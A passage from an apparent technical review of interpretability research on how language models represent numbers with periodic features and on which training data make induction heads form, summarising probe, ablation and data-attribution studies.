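The two harshest conditions changed the numbers themselves. Swapping kept every word in place but replaced the numbers in a sequence with numbers that appeared one after another elsewhere in the corpus. For example, "Heat the oven to 180 and bake for 25 minutes" might become "Heat the oven to 12 and bake for 13 minutes", with the new numbers taken from a sentence about children's ages. Resampling replaced each number with one drawn at random according to how often each number occurs in the corpus, so it also destroyed the order of the numbers.

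| Training condition | κ for the last digit (%) |
|---|---|
| Original text | 85.4 |
| At most 8 numbers per segment | 77.2 |
| At most 2 numbers per segment | 53.0 |
| 1 number per segment | 45.0 |
| Windows of 64 tokens | 72.0 |
| Windows of 8 tokens | 51.7 |
| Windows of 4 tokens | 47.4 |
| Windows of 2 tokens | 40.6 |
| Numbers swapped between contexts | 28.8 |
| Numbers resampled by frequency | chance |

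The peaks hardly changed in any of these conditions. Even the model trained on resampled numbers had them, so number frequencies are enough to produce the peaks, but not to make the last digit readable.

Resampling is the cleanest comparison in the table. It keeps the words, the architecture and, on average, the frequency of every number, so the drop to chance must come from losing the relations between numbers and their surrounding text.

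Those relations are of at least two kinds. A model that sees only one number per segment can't learn from numbers appearing together, but it still scores 45.0, so the words around a number carry information about its last digit. Similarly, the months kept their circle after their co-occurrences with each other were removed. In the swapped text, the numbers keep a natural order but are unrelated to the words, and the score of 28.8 shows that the order helps a little by itself.

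The 85.4 points can't be divided cleanly between these sources. Each segment ends about halfway to the next number, so limiting the numbers also shortens the context. Shorter context matters by itself, since windows of 64 tokens lose 13 points even though they allow many numbers. The information also overlaps, since a model with two-token windows sees only one neighbouring token at a time but does nearly as well as the model with one number per segment.

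The original model scored 96.1 for n mod 2, 63.5 for n mod 5, 34.9 for n mod 4 and close to chance for 3, 7 and 9. It is odd that the score is lower for n mod 5 than for n mod 10, since the last digit determines both. This is probably because a linear probe has to give each answer a single convex region. To read n mod 5, it must fit the numbers ending in 3 and those ending in 8 into one region without including any others, which may be impossible if other groups lie between them. The score therefore depends on how the model arranges the numbers as well as on what information it has.

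Larger models do better on the other divisors. Llama-3-8B scores 99.8 for 3 but is at chance for 7. DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, scores 98.8 for 3, 84.4 for 7 and 92.0 for 9. Training on decimal text evidently favours learning 2, 5 and 10, but models can learn other divisors too.

### Changing the architecture and the optimizer

Fu and colleagues kept the original text fixed and compared the transformer with three recurrent networks, which read text in order and carry a summary of it forward. Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2 are recent designs that update this summary in a simplified, linear way, and the LSTM dates from 1997. AdamW and Muon are two rules for updating weights.

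| Architecture | κ with AdamW (%) | κ with Muon (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 72.1 | 85.4 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 69.7 | 77.8 |
| Mamba-2 | 80.1 | 76.7 |
| LSTM | near chance | not reported |

Attention is unnecessary, since two networks without it come close to the transformer. The LSTM has more power at period 10 than the transformer, but the best ratio between its two scatters is about a hundred times smaller. The LSTM's spectrum also closely resembles that of the raw frequencies, so it seems to have learned little about numbers except how common they are.

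The LSTM differed from the others in more than its type of recurrence. It had 101 million parameters outside the embeddings, compared with about 185 million for the others, and it used dropout and no normalisation. When Fu and colleagues later added residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output as in a transformer, its score rose to 39 for the last digit and 85 for n mod 2. The missing residual connections therefore explain part of the failure, but such connections make deep networks easier to train in general, so the LSTM may have improved on numbers because it improved at everything.

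Changing the optimizer to Muon raised the transformer's score by 13 points and Gated DeltaNet's by 8, but lowered Mamba-2's by 3. In the Muon runs, AdamW still updated the embeddings, at the same learning rate as in the other runs. Muon must therefore have changed the number embeddings indirectly, through its effect on the layers above them.

In the transformer, the peaks and the probe's accuracy both grew smoothly throughout training, without the sudden jump seen in small networks trained on modular addition.

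### Training on arithmetic alone

Models can acquire this structure from data other than text. Fu and colleagues also trained transformers from scratch on only sums, with two random seeds for each optimizer.

In one version, the numbers had up to nine digits, which the tokenizer splits into groups of three. To add 347,912 and 125,403, for example, the network has to add 912 and 403 to get 1,315, write 315 and carry the 1. The next group is then 347 + 125 + 1, or 473. Ordinary addition therefore requires the network to compute each output token as a sum modulo 1,000. The network also used the same vectors to read numbers and to score possible answers, so learning to compute these sums directly shaped its number embeddings. Both optimizers produced the same peaks and nearly perfect probe scores for 2, 5 and 10.

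The other version used only sums up to 999, so every number was a single token and no sum wrapped around. There are about 500,000 such sums, and each network saw each one roughly 1,000 times. With Muon, the embeddings had peaks at periods unrelated to 10. With AdamW, the network suddenly learned to generalise on one seed but never did on the other. The probes stayed near chance throughout.

The data explain this difference well. When 347 is a single token, the input does not show its digits, and if no sum exceeds 999, addition modulo 1,000 and addition modulo 1,111 give the same answers. Training therefore does not favor one period over another, much as training with a prime modulus does not favor particular frequencies.

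The same reasoning explains an earlier puzzle. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, trained GPT-2-XL from scratch to add numbers up to 260, each a single token. It reached 94.4% accuracy, and its wrong answers were often off by one. It had no peaks at periods such as 2, 5 and 10. The pretrained GPT-2-XL had these peaks and reached 99.7% after further training on the same sums.

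They then tested whether the embeddings were responsible. GPT-2 small, trained from scratch, got 54% of sums right. When they gave it the pretrained embeddings, froze them and trained everything else from random weights, it reached 100% with all five seeds. This is good evidence that what a model learns about numbers from text helps it to add. But it doesn't show that the Fourier features are responsible, because pretrained embeddings also contain other information, such as a number's approximate size.

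The numeral system can change the periods too. Fu and colleagues trained networks on six-digit addition written in base 10, base 15 and base 16. Probes were perfect for periods 2, 5 and 10 in base 10, and for periods 3, 5 and 15 in base 15. In base 16, the peaks were at arbitrary frequencies and the probes performed at chance. Addition relates quantities in the same way in any base, so these differences come from the notation.

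Their explanation is the Chinese Remainder Theorem, by which 10 splits into 2 and 5, and 15 into 3 and 5, but 16 doesn't split because it is a power of 2. This fits the three cases but leaves gaps. With three decimal digits per token, the modulus is 1,000, which splits into 8 and 125, not 2 and 5. The sum of two even numbers is also even in base 16, so parity could have been useful to a network there too.

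The training method also matters when the task is the same. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) compares two models trained on multiplication. One represented the ten digits as the corners of a pentagonal prism, with the even digits on one pentagon and the odd digits on the other, an arrangement that combines a few Fourier features. The other model had ordinary fine-tuning, and its digits showed no obvious pattern.

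### Do models use Fourier features to add?

Fu and colleagues offer one indirect test of whether the features that a probe can read help a model add. They trained two of their models further on six-digit and nine-digit addition. The model pretrained on the original text learned much faster than the one pretrained on text with resampled numbers. But the slower model had never seen numbers used meaningfully, so it may have lacked much more than those features.

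Zhou and colleagues tested the features directly in the GPT-2-XL model they had further trained on addition. When the model added 15 and 93, for example, some components raised the logits of all numbers near 108, and others raised those of all even numbers or of numbers with the right last digit. Together, these increases single out 108. Long waves determine the answer's rough size, and short waves, with periods of about 10 or less, determine the exact digit.

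The researchers then filtered out the long or the short waves from the outputs of the attention layers, the MLP layers or both. Without a filter, the model was right 99.7% of the time.

| Waves removed | Accuracy: attention | Accuracy: MLPs | Accuracy: both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long periods | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Short periods | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

The account predicts the kinds of mistakes the model made, which is more convincing than the drop in accuracy because almost any damage lowers accuracy. Without long waves in the MLPs, the model still got the last digit right but missed by 10, 50 or 100. Without short waves in the attention layers, it missed by less than 6.

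But this model had been trained specifically to add. For models without that training, Zhou and colleagues had only indirect evidence. Two such models, GPT-J and Phi-2, had similar periodic patterns in their outputs, and 93% of GPT-J's wrong answers were off by a multiple of 10.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, ran causal tests on the general-purpose models GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They modelled the activation for a number *a* as a combination of nine terms: *a* itself, plus a sine and a cosine for each of the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. They called this shape a generalised helix because a line combined with a circle makes a helix.

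Researchers tested the helix with activation patching. They ran the model on a sum with the wrong first number, then replaced that number's activation with the helix's approximation of the right one. In GPT-J, patching in the real activation raised the logit of the right answer by 8.3, and patching in the helix approximation raised it by 7.2. A polynomial with the same number of terms raised it by only 3.1, and a helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect. The helix did less well on some other tasks, such as integer division, so it doesn't capture everything the model represents about a number.

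Kantamneni and Tegmark also claim that the models add with the Clock algorithm, by rotating one helix by the other. In GPT-J, attention heads copy the helices for a and b to the last token. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for a + b, and later layers turn it into an answer. The researchers identified what goes into the middle layers and what comes out, but not how those layers combine the two helices. They couldn't isolate the multiplication that distinguishes the Clock from alternatives such as the Pizza, so they didn't demonstrate that the models use the Clock.

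### The bag of heuristics

According to *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024), the models have no single algorithm for arithmetic. Each important neuron applies a simple rule, and the models produce the right answer because many of these rules raise its score slightly. For 226 − 68, one neuron responds because the result lies between 150 and 180, another might respond because the first number is even, and together the neurons give 158 the highest score.

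They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two sizes of Llama 3 on all four basic arithmetic operations. In Llama-3-8B, they found a circuit of a few attention heads and most of the MLPs, with a faithfulness of 0.96. About 200 neurons per layer in the middle and later layers were enough to keep its faithfulness high. They defined types of rule from neurons' activations, then checked automatically which neurons matched them. This classified 91% of the top neurons.

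Two ablation tests support this account. In the first, the researchers removed all the neurons of one type. Accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on problems to which those neurons' rule applied, and by less on other problems. In the second, they removed, for each problem, only neurons whose rules fit its numbers. This hurt performance far more than removing the same number of neurons whose rules didn't fit.

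The account explained errors less well. Problems that the model got wrong had more matching neurons, on average, than problems it got right, although the neurons favoured the correct answer slightly less strongly on the problems it got wrong.

Nikankin and colleagues also followed Pythia-6.9B through training. The rules were already the main source of correct answers at the earliest checkpoint that did arithmetic well, and their number grew gradually. The researchers found no sign that the rules had replaced a different mechanism.

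They describe the Fourier account as incomplete, but it and the heuristic account disagree less than their names suggest. A neuron that responds whenever a sum leaves remainder 2 after division by 5 is a heuristic in one account and a Fourier feature of period 5 in the other. Removing the neuron should reduce accuracy on the same sums under either account, so the ablation tests can't show which is right. The accounts differ on whether the neurons are a loose collection or parts of an organised whole.

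### Newer evidence from Llama

The 28 neurons that Feucht and colleagues found in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B fall into separate clusters with periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and each cluster writes to its own plane in the residual stream. Within a cluster, the neurons' outputs combine into an arrow whose angle gives the answer to the addition problem modulo that period. For 18 + 4, the arrow in the period-5 plane points to 2, because 22 leaves remainder 2 when divided by 5. When the researchers removed all the other neurons in the layer's MLP, accuracy on addition fell only from 95% to 86%.

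The researchers also used probes trained only on plain addition to set the waves inside the model to match a different sum as it answered a question about months. The sum for "four months after March" is 7, and setting it to 6 should turn July into June. This generally moved the model's answers to the chosen target, although the researchers had to make the waves ten times stronger than normal.

Layer 18 may also contain the multiplication that Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't find in GPT-J. Each neuron in Llama's MLPs multiplies two readings of the residual stream. On questions about months, days and hours, one reading depends on the starting point and the other on the number to add in about 17 of the 28 neurons. But on plain addition, both readings depend on both numbers in all 28, perhaps because earlier layers have begun to combine them.

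This favours the Fourier account for that layer but doesn't rule out the heuristics, because a set of separate rules covering every remainder would also produce an arrow pointing the right way. Looking for rules about ranges would be a better test. A neuron that responds to results from 150 to 180 but not from 250 to 280 can't be following a wave of period 100. Feucht and colleagues used sums of at most 200, which can hardly reveal this difference, while Nikankin and colleagues used numbers up to 1,000. Llama may well use waves for the last digits and something closer to separate rules for the overall size.

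Improving a model's arithmetic is in some ways a stronger test than damaging it, because an arbitrary change is unlikely to help. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* reports that some number embeddings fit their model's wave pattern poorly, and that moving them closer to the pattern made the model more accurate. Štefánik and colleagues also found that strengthening the waves inside a model can reduce its errors. These results indicate that the models rely on the waves, but they don't show which algorithm uses them.

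Another possibility is that models add digit by digit. *Close enough?* (2026) summarises work by Baeumel and colleagues, who found separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds, even in models where a three-digit number is a single token. The units circuit could still use waves, since the last digit repeats every 10 numbers, but adding digit by digit also requires a way to carry a 1.

Carrying is hard to study with the usual methods. *Parasite Features* (2026) tests searches that train a map from a model's activations to a variable the researcher has proposed. One variable was the carried 1 in 27 + 64. If a model uses it, removing it should change the answer from 91 to 81. But these searches can find a direction that changes the answer as predicted but that the model doesn't normally use. One search found a direction for an invented grammar rule in which masculine subjects take singular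 verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones.

Feucht and colleagues used a similar search to locate the sum in layer 18. This objection applies less to their steering result, because they trained the probes to read sums in plain addition, not to change the answers to questions about months.

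## Induction heads: which training text makes them form

Researchers largely agree that an induction head, with the help of a previous-token head, copies the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. They can therefore concentrate on why training produces such heads. To study this, they have counted repetitions in real text, generated artificial text with chosen properties, and deleted documents from a model's training data.

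### Why repeated pairs reward copying

At each position, training penalises a model by −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Suppose a model predicts only from how common word pairs are, and gives "Dragan" a probability of 0.001 after "Vesna". If "Dragan" does come next, the penalty is 6.9. If a model uses an earlier "Vesna Dragan" in the same text to raise the probability to 0.5, the penalty is only 0.7.

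Copying can also increase the penalty. If the text continues with "Vesna opened", a model that has moved half of its probability to "Dragan" has halved the probability of "opened", which adds 0.7 to the penalty. How much copying helps therefore depends on how often words recur and how reliably the same word follows them when they do.

In this example, the benefit of copying grows faster than the reliability of the repetition. If the same word follows 10% of the time and the model moves 10% of its probability to it, the average penalty at repeated words falls by about 0.37. If the same word follows 50% of the time and the model moves half of its probability to it, the penalty falls by about 2.8, which is more than seven times as much for repetition that is five times as reliable.

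Early evidence that this kind of repetition matters came from images. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022), Chan and colleagues trained networks to label an image after seeing other images with their labels. A network can store the labels in its weights or read them from the examples in its input, and the second method is called in-context learning. Bursty data, in which the same classes appear in clusters, favoured in-context learning over stored labels. Networks became good at both only when the classes followed a Zipfian distribution, in which a few are very common and most are rare.

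### When the heads form in models trained on web text

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, studied the question in natural language by training small models from scratch on a billion tokens of English web text. Their main model had 50 million parameters and two layers, which is normally the fewest layers that can form an induction head.

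To detect the heads, they gave the model a random sequence, usually of 50 tokens, twice in a row. They measured the attention from each token in the second copy to the token that had followed it in the first. Because the sequence is random, a model can't do well by remembering common phrases. In runs where heads formed, this attention score stayed flat at first, then rose abruptly and levelled off.

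They varied the batch size B, which is the number of sequences the model processes before each update of its weights, and the context size C, which is the number of tokens in each sequence. From 35 models, they estimated how many tokens a model has processed when the heads begin to form:

N = e^13.26 × B^0.63 × C^0.38

With B = 16 and C = 1,024, this gives about 574,000 × 5.74 × 13.9, or 46 million tokens. Each update covers 16 × 1,024 = 16,384 tokens, so the heads should begin to form after about 2,800 updates. In three runs with these settings and different random seeds, the heads began to form after roughly 3,200 updates on average, or 53 million tokens.

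Doubling the batch size cuts the number of updates needed for induction heads to form by 23%, but it raises the number of tokens needed by 55% because each update uses twice as many tokens.

Predicted and observed token counts had a correlation of .986. Some of that agreement follows from the definition of N, which is the number of updates multiplied by B and C. In a harder test, predicting the number of updates for models left out of the fit, the formula still explained 77 to 93% of the variation.

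Model size was not a significant predictor. Once the formula included batch and context size, adding the number of parameters hardly changed its predictions. The 35 models included Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters.

The formula may fail for very long contexts. In separate runs with a batch size of 128, the longest contexts seemed to make induction heads form later rather than earlier. Aoyama and colleagues suggest that a longer context also makes the right earlier token harder to find, though they did not show that this caused the delay.

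No induction heads formed when contexts were only 4, 8 or 16 tokens long. More than 95% of contexts this short contained no repeated word pair, so the models had few chances to benefit from copying.

Shortening the context changes more than the amount of repetition, so the researchers also varied repetition by itself. They kept the batch and context sizes fixed and selected natural passages so that a chosen share contained at least one repeated pair. With a higher share, induction heads grew faster and ended up stronger, but did not start forming detectably earlier. When only 30% of passages contained a repeated pair, no induction heads formed.

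This is good evidence that repetition matters, because the researchers selected passages without changing their wording. The selection may still have changed the mix of subjects and styles, since product lists, for example, contain more repetition than news stories.

### How often and how reliably pairs must repeat

Aoyama and colleagues defined two quantities to measure repetition more precisely. Frequency is the share of tokens that have already occurred in the same context. Reliability is the share of those repeated tokens whose next token also followed an earlier occurrence.

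If each word counts as a token, "the cat saw the dog and the cat ran off" has ten tokens. Three of them are repeats (the second "the", the third "the" and the second "cat"), so the frequency is 0.3. Of these three, only the third "the" is followed by a word that also followed an earlier "the", so the reliability is one third.

They then generated artificial text with chosen values of both. They sampled each token based on the one before it, using probabilities from word pairs in web text, and adjusted the sampling in the second half of each 64-token sequence to reach the target rates. They trained 60 models, each on a different combination of values.

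The results showed a fairly sharp boundary, which they summarised as

reliability = 0.156 × frequency^(−0.378)

Above this line, the fitted attention score of the best head exceeds one half. Weaker heads can form just below it.

| Frequency of repeated tokens | Reliability needed |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.89 |
| 0.1 | 0.37 |
| 0.3 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.16 |

Whether induction heads form depends on the reliability of the repeated pairs as well as their number. With a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.9, 9% of tokens complete a repeated pair, and heads formed. Reversing the two values gives the same 9%, but no heads formed. This fits the earlier calculation, in which the value of copying rises faster than its reliability.

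The boundary doesn't transfer directly to real text. In 64-token passages of the web text used for training, the average frequency was 0.17 and the average reliability was only 0.07. At that frequency, the formula requires a reliability of about 0.30, yet models trained on such passages formed induction heads. The gap remains large even allowing that the generator controlled only half of each artificial sequence.

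A likely reason is that real text repeats itself unevenly. In the artificial text, every token was equally likely to be part of a repeated pair, and Aoyama and colleagues leave open whether that is realistic. In the web text, the standard deviation of reliability across passages was larger than its average. A few very repetitive passages may therefore be responsible for much of the formation of induction heads, and an average over the whole corpus does not show them.

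Other properties of the text mattered mainly near the boundary. In a further experiment, Aoyama and colleagues generated text from nine invented sets of word statistics. At a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3, heads formed only when the words had a Zipfian distribution and fell into categories whose members had similar neighbours. At much higher rates of repetition, neither property was necessary.

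Induction heads formed only when each word in the training text affected the next. If the generator ignored the previous word when it proposed a new one, the attention measure showed no induction heads, even when 90% of tokens were repeats with a reliability of 0.9. Some of those models still learned to predict the repeated token. They may have copied it using another mechanism, so the attention measure could miss part of what models learn from repetition.

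### When a model can memorise instead

Repetition within a sequence is not enough to make induction heads form if the model has an easier way to predict what comes next. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) studied this with Markov chains. A Markov chain produces a sequence of states in which each state depends only on the one before, according to a fixed table of probabilities.

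They generated K random tables, each for ten possible states, and kept them fixed during training. Every training sequence came from one of these tables, but the input did not identify which one. A two-layer transformer had to predict each next state. It learned one of four strategies, depending on K and on how long it had trained:

| | Uses how often each state occurs | Uses which states follow which |
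|---|---|---|
| Generalises | Predicts states that are common in this sequence | Predicts what followed the current state earlier in this sequence |
| Memorises | Works out the table from the state counts and recalls it | Works out the table from pairs of states and recalls it |

Only the strategy in the upper right uses an induction head. Suppose state 3 has occurred five times before, followed four times by state 7 and once by state 2. If the current state is 3, this strategy predicts 7 with about 80% probability. It works for any table, including one the network has never encountered.

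All the networks began by predicting the states that were common in the sequence, but what they did next depended on the diversity of the data. With fewer than about 94 tables, they memorised, first using state counts and then gradually using pairs. With more tables, they abruptly formed an induction head. Between 94 and roughly 7,000 tables, the induction head was temporary, and with enough training the network switched to memorising. Gibson and colleagues estimate that above 7,000 tables the network would never switch. They infer this from how steeply the switching time rose with the number of tables, because no experiment could run long enough to confirm it.

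The sequences had only ten states, so they were full of repeats on both sides of these borders, but a stored table was enough on only one side of each. Similarly, a language model can store the fact that "Dragan" follows "Vesna" if many documents mention the same person, but it has to get an unfamiliar name from the context.

The first layer of the memorising circuit attends to the previous state, as in the induction circuit. Instead of attending to earlier occurrences of the current state, the second layer averages information about pairs across the whole sequence, which produces a vector that identifies the table. When the researchers copied this vector from a sequence generated by table B into one generated by table A, the network predicted according to table B.

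### A race between two circuits

Gibson and colleagues attribute the border at 94 tables to a race between circuits. When one circuit starts to predict better, the network relies on it more, and the slower circuit receives weaker training signals. A small early lead can therefore decide which circuit forms, even if the other would have been better in the end. Networks trained on many more tables still memorise them eventually, so the border doesn't mark the point where memorising becomes impossible.

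They tested this by changing how quickly the network learned each solution. Slowing the learning of previous-state attention roughly doubled the data diversity needed for the network to use an induction head rather than memorise. Speeding up memorising, by giving the network the identity of the table that produced each sequence, raised that threshold tenfold.

Near the border, the same data can produce either circuit, and which one appears depends on the random seed. Among 64 networks trained on the same 94 tables with different seeds, some formed an induction head early, and others had still not formed one after 50,000 updates.

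Gibson and colleagues also explained why the induction head appears so suddenly. In a simplified network without MLPs, they reduced the head to two numbers: δ, how strongly the first layer attends to the previous state, and β, how strongly the second layer attends to matches. Neither is much use without the other, so most of the benefit depends on their product, βδ. When both are near zero, the training signal for either is very weak.

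It isn't zero, however, because the sequences contain two small biases that push both numbers upwards. Early in training, the numbers grow at roughly

dδ/dt ≈ F / 3N

dβ/dt ≈ I · H / 3N

where N is the length of the sequence and H is the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N. F measures how much more likely than chance a sequence is to return to the state it was in two steps earlier, which makes attending to the previous state slightly useful. I measures how strongly each state depends on the last. Once δ and β are large enough to help each other, they grow rapidly and the loss drops.

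To test the theory, the researchers resampled one state near the end of each sequence, which removed the bias in F. The theory predicts that δ will then grow with the square of training time rather than linearly, and it did.

Both F and I are zero if every state is independent of the one before. This may help explain why Aoyama and colleagues found no heads, by the attention measure, when the generator did not use the previous word. The match is only suggestive, because their method of adding repetition also made the tokens depend on each other.

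The two studies appear to disagree about the effect of sequence length. In Gibson and colleagues' theory, longer sequences require more updates before the head forms, whereas in web text they usually require fewer. Gibson and colleagues' sequences have only ten states, so even short ones contain plenty of repeats, and lengthening them mostly weakens the two biases. In web text, a longer passage contains many more repeated pairs. Gibson and colleagues also found that their formula for length did not hold for networks with more sophisticated optimizers or position encodings, so it is a poor guide to language models.

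### Whether the text must be hierarchical

In a third proposal, Rohweder, Dutta and Gurevych (2026) argue that the layered organisation of text produces induction heads and two other phenomena (*Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale*). A document has a subject, each of its paragraphs has a narrower subject, and both affect the choice of words.

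A function vector is a compact representation of a task that a model builds from examples in its prompt. Adding the vector to the model's activations on another prompt can make it perform the same task. In the Hydra effect, a model's remaining components compensate when a researcher removes one, as the backup name movers do in GPT-2. Wang and colleagues suggested that dropout caused these backups. Rohweder and colleagues instead point to redundancy in the text, because several paragraphs can each provide evidence of the same overall subject.

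They built a simple version of this structure. Each sequence had one hidden "subject", and each segment had a hidden "subtopic" that depended on the subject. The last token of a segment depended on both, so earlier segments helped predict it. In the flat version, they removed the subject but kept the segments and their surface statistics.

Transformers trained on the hierarchical sequences scored much higher for induction heads, function vectors and compensation between heads, and these differences appeared across random seeds. Evidence of compensation between whole layers was weaker and was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

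Rohweder and colleagues then trained larger models on two kinds of artificial text. In the first, each token depended only on a fixed number of preceding tokens. The second came from a grammar that built documents out of sections, sentences and phrases. The model trained on the second kind formed induction heads after about 6,000 steps, on a path similar to that of OLMo-1B, a language model trained on natural text. The model trained on the first kind showed neither induction heads nor the Hydra effect.

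They conclude from the simpler experiment that hierarchy is an "absolute necessity" for all three phenomena. That claim is too strong for induction heads. Induction heads also formed in models trained on Gibson and colleagues' sequences, which have only one hidden variable (the choice of table), and on Aoyama and colleagues' artificial text, which has no hidden subjects or subtopics.

The flat controls removed long-range dependencies as well as hierarchy. When segments share no overall subject, or each token depends only on the last few, looking further back doesn't improve the network's predictions. The grammar, meanwhile, gave each document its own set of common words, which would tend to make words recur in clusters, like the classes in Chan and colleagues' bursty data.

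These experiments all fit the narrower conclusion that induction heads form when earlier text contains useful information that the model hasn't stored in its weights. Hierarchy is a common source of such information, but repeated pairs and unfamiliar tables can also provide it. The argument may be stronger for function vectors and the Hydra effect, which the other two studies did not test in the same way.

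### Tracing a head back to particular documents

All these experiments changed the text as a whole, so they can't show which documents in a real corpus help an induction head form. Retraining a model without each document in turn would show this, but there are far too many documents. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Chen, Luo and Pan, 2026) instead estimates each document's effect with an influence function.

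An influence function estimates how some property of a trained model would change if one training sample counted slightly more. For a sample z, the formula is

influence(z) = −∇f · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z)

Here f is the property of interest, L(z) is the model's loss on the sample, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights. H describes the curvature of the training loss, which determines how far a given gradient moves the weights.

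Suppose a model has a single weight, and a small increase in that weight raises f by twice the increase and lowers the loss on a document by half the increase. Then ∇f = 2 and ∇L(z) = −0.5. With a curvature of 4, the influence is −2 × ¼ × (−0.5) = 0.25. Because the influence is positive, training more on this document should increase f.

Influence functions usually predict a model's outputs and use all its weights, but Chen and colleagues used only the weights of one attention head. For induction heads, they defined f as how much the head raises the logits of the tokens it should copy in repeated random sequences. They approximated the curvature because calculating it exactly for a real head would be impractical.

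This method measures only a document's direct effect on the chosen head. An induction head depends on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, so a document could help it indirectly by improving that earlier head. The researchers therefore analysed previous-token heads separately.

### Deleting and repeating the influential samples

An influence score is only a prediction, so Chen and colleagues checked the scores by retraining. They used the four smallest Pythia models, with 14 to 160 million parameters, and focused on the period when the heads form. For the 14-million-parameter model, that period covered 1,000 updates and about a million training samples. They selected the 100,000 samples with the highest scores, then either removed their effect on the weights or inserted extra copies.

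Deleting these samples delayed or weakened the heads, and repeating them made the heads form sooner. Deleting or repeating the same number of random samples had almost no effect, so the influence scores had identified samples that affected the heads' development.

Many of the top samples were highly repetitive, including XML, mathematical text in LaTeX, program code, database records and long strings of meaningless characters. XML repeats its tags, and LaTeX repeats its commands and symbols, so both give a model many chances to copy.

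This fits Aoyama and colleagues' statistics for different corpora. In 64-token passages, the average reliability of repetition was about 0.35 in the Pile, the mixed collection used to train Pythia, and 0.07 in the web text. This may be because mixed collections include more code and technical material, though reliability also varied widely within the Pile.

The number of repeated phrases explains only part of the effect. In another comparison, Chen and colleagues inserted samples that matched the influential ones in repeated two- and three-token sequences and in other properties, such as source. The samples chosen by influence still had a stronger effect. They may have had useful regularities that those counts didn't capture, such as repetition over longer distances.

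The researchers also used a language model to extract patterns from the top samples and write programs that generated synthetic text from those patterns. Inserting this text raised the induction scores by 10 to 16% at the end of the period studied. Patterns extracted for the 14-million-parameter model helped the 160-million-parameter model more than its own patterns did, so the useful features are evidently not specific to one set of weights.

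Changing the samples also changed how well the models used context in general. Chen and colleagues measured how much better a model predicts tokens late in a passage than tokens near its beginning. This advantage developed more slowly when they delayed the induction heads and faster when they made the heads form sooner. They interpret this as causal evidence that induction heads support in-context learning. But deleting a document removes everything it teaches, so repetitive documents might promote induction heads and in-context learning separately. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that such confounding is possible.

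### Whether the heads form and how fast

Deleting the influential samples delayed the heads, but the models eventually reached comparable induction scores, so no particular set of documents seems to have been essential. The influential samples were spread evenly through the period studied, so the sudden appearance of the heads did not coincide with a sudden increase in helpful text. Replacing the influential samples from one stage with those from an earlier or later stage worked about as well.

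When Chen and colleagues ignored a random 95% of the samples during part of training, induction heads still grew noticeably. The remaining 5% had roughly the same statistics as the full set.

Together, the experiments suggest that the statistics of the corpus mainly determine whether induction heads form, while particular documents mostly affect how fast they form. Deleting about 10% of samples for a limited period left plenty of repetition in the rest. When Aoyama and colleagues instead limited repeated pairs to 30% of passages throughout training, the heads did not form. These interventions differ largely in scale, since deleting enough repetitive documents would also change the statistics of the corpus.

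It is also hard to distinguish a head that will never form from one that forms very slowly. Aoyama and colleagues trained each of their own models on a billion tokens, and a head that was absent at the end might have appeared with more training. Gibson and colleagues' results show that a head can also disappear with further training.

A model can keep its ability to copy, and its score can stay stable, while the heads that do the copying change. In the 160-million-parameter model, altering the data weakened some induction heads and strengthened others. Someone who followed only one head might wrongly conclude that the model had lost the mechanism.

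The evidence comes mostly from small models. Aoyama and colleagues trained none larger than 350 million parameters, although they tested larger, existing Pythia models. Their finding that size doesn't matter also appears not to hold for very small models. For Pythia's batch and context sizes, their formula predicts that heads begin to form after about 390 updates. In Chen and colleagues' runs, the main rise in the 14-million-parameter model came between updates 1,200 and 2,000, while the 160-million-parameter model had formed its heads by about update 800. However, the two groups used different measures, and the smallest model was outside the range of the original fit.

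Chen and colleagues also traced influential training samples for two larger models, OLMo-2 with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, but did not retrain them. The top samples included lists of similar words, tables of months and values, and repeated search phrases. The researchers suggest that larger models learn from more abstract repetition, such as a recurring template whose words change. That is plausible, but it is based on reading a small number of examples. Without retraining, nobody knows whether deleting these samples would make induction heads form later, as it did in the small models.

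## Comparing released models across sizes, architectures and corpora

The controlled experiments on induction heads used small models because each condition required training a new model. Comparing released models takes much less compute and includes larger models, but the researcher can't control how the models differ.

Much of this work concerns the universality hypothesis. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues proposed it for image-recognition networks in *Zoom In* (2020), suggesting that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks". They use "feature" to mean a neuron or combination of neurons that detects some property of the input. In four networks with different architectures, the researchers had found neurons that detect curves and others that detect boundaries between coarse and fine patterns. A couple of such features also appeared in networks trained on a different collection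 of photographs.

Olah and colleagues called this evidence anecdotal. Two neurons in different networks can respond to mostly the same pictures without detecting the same thing, as when one detects fur and the other detects dogs' bodies. They wanted researchers to study such features carefully in each network and then check whether similar weights connect them. If the hypothesis is true, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of features. If it is mostly false, they would have to study a few important models individually.

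A circuit that recurs across models, like the wave patterns many models share in their number embeddings, may come from the task, from similar training texts or from a shared architecture. Comparing models can test one of these explanations only if the models differ in the proposed cause.

### What counts as the same circuit

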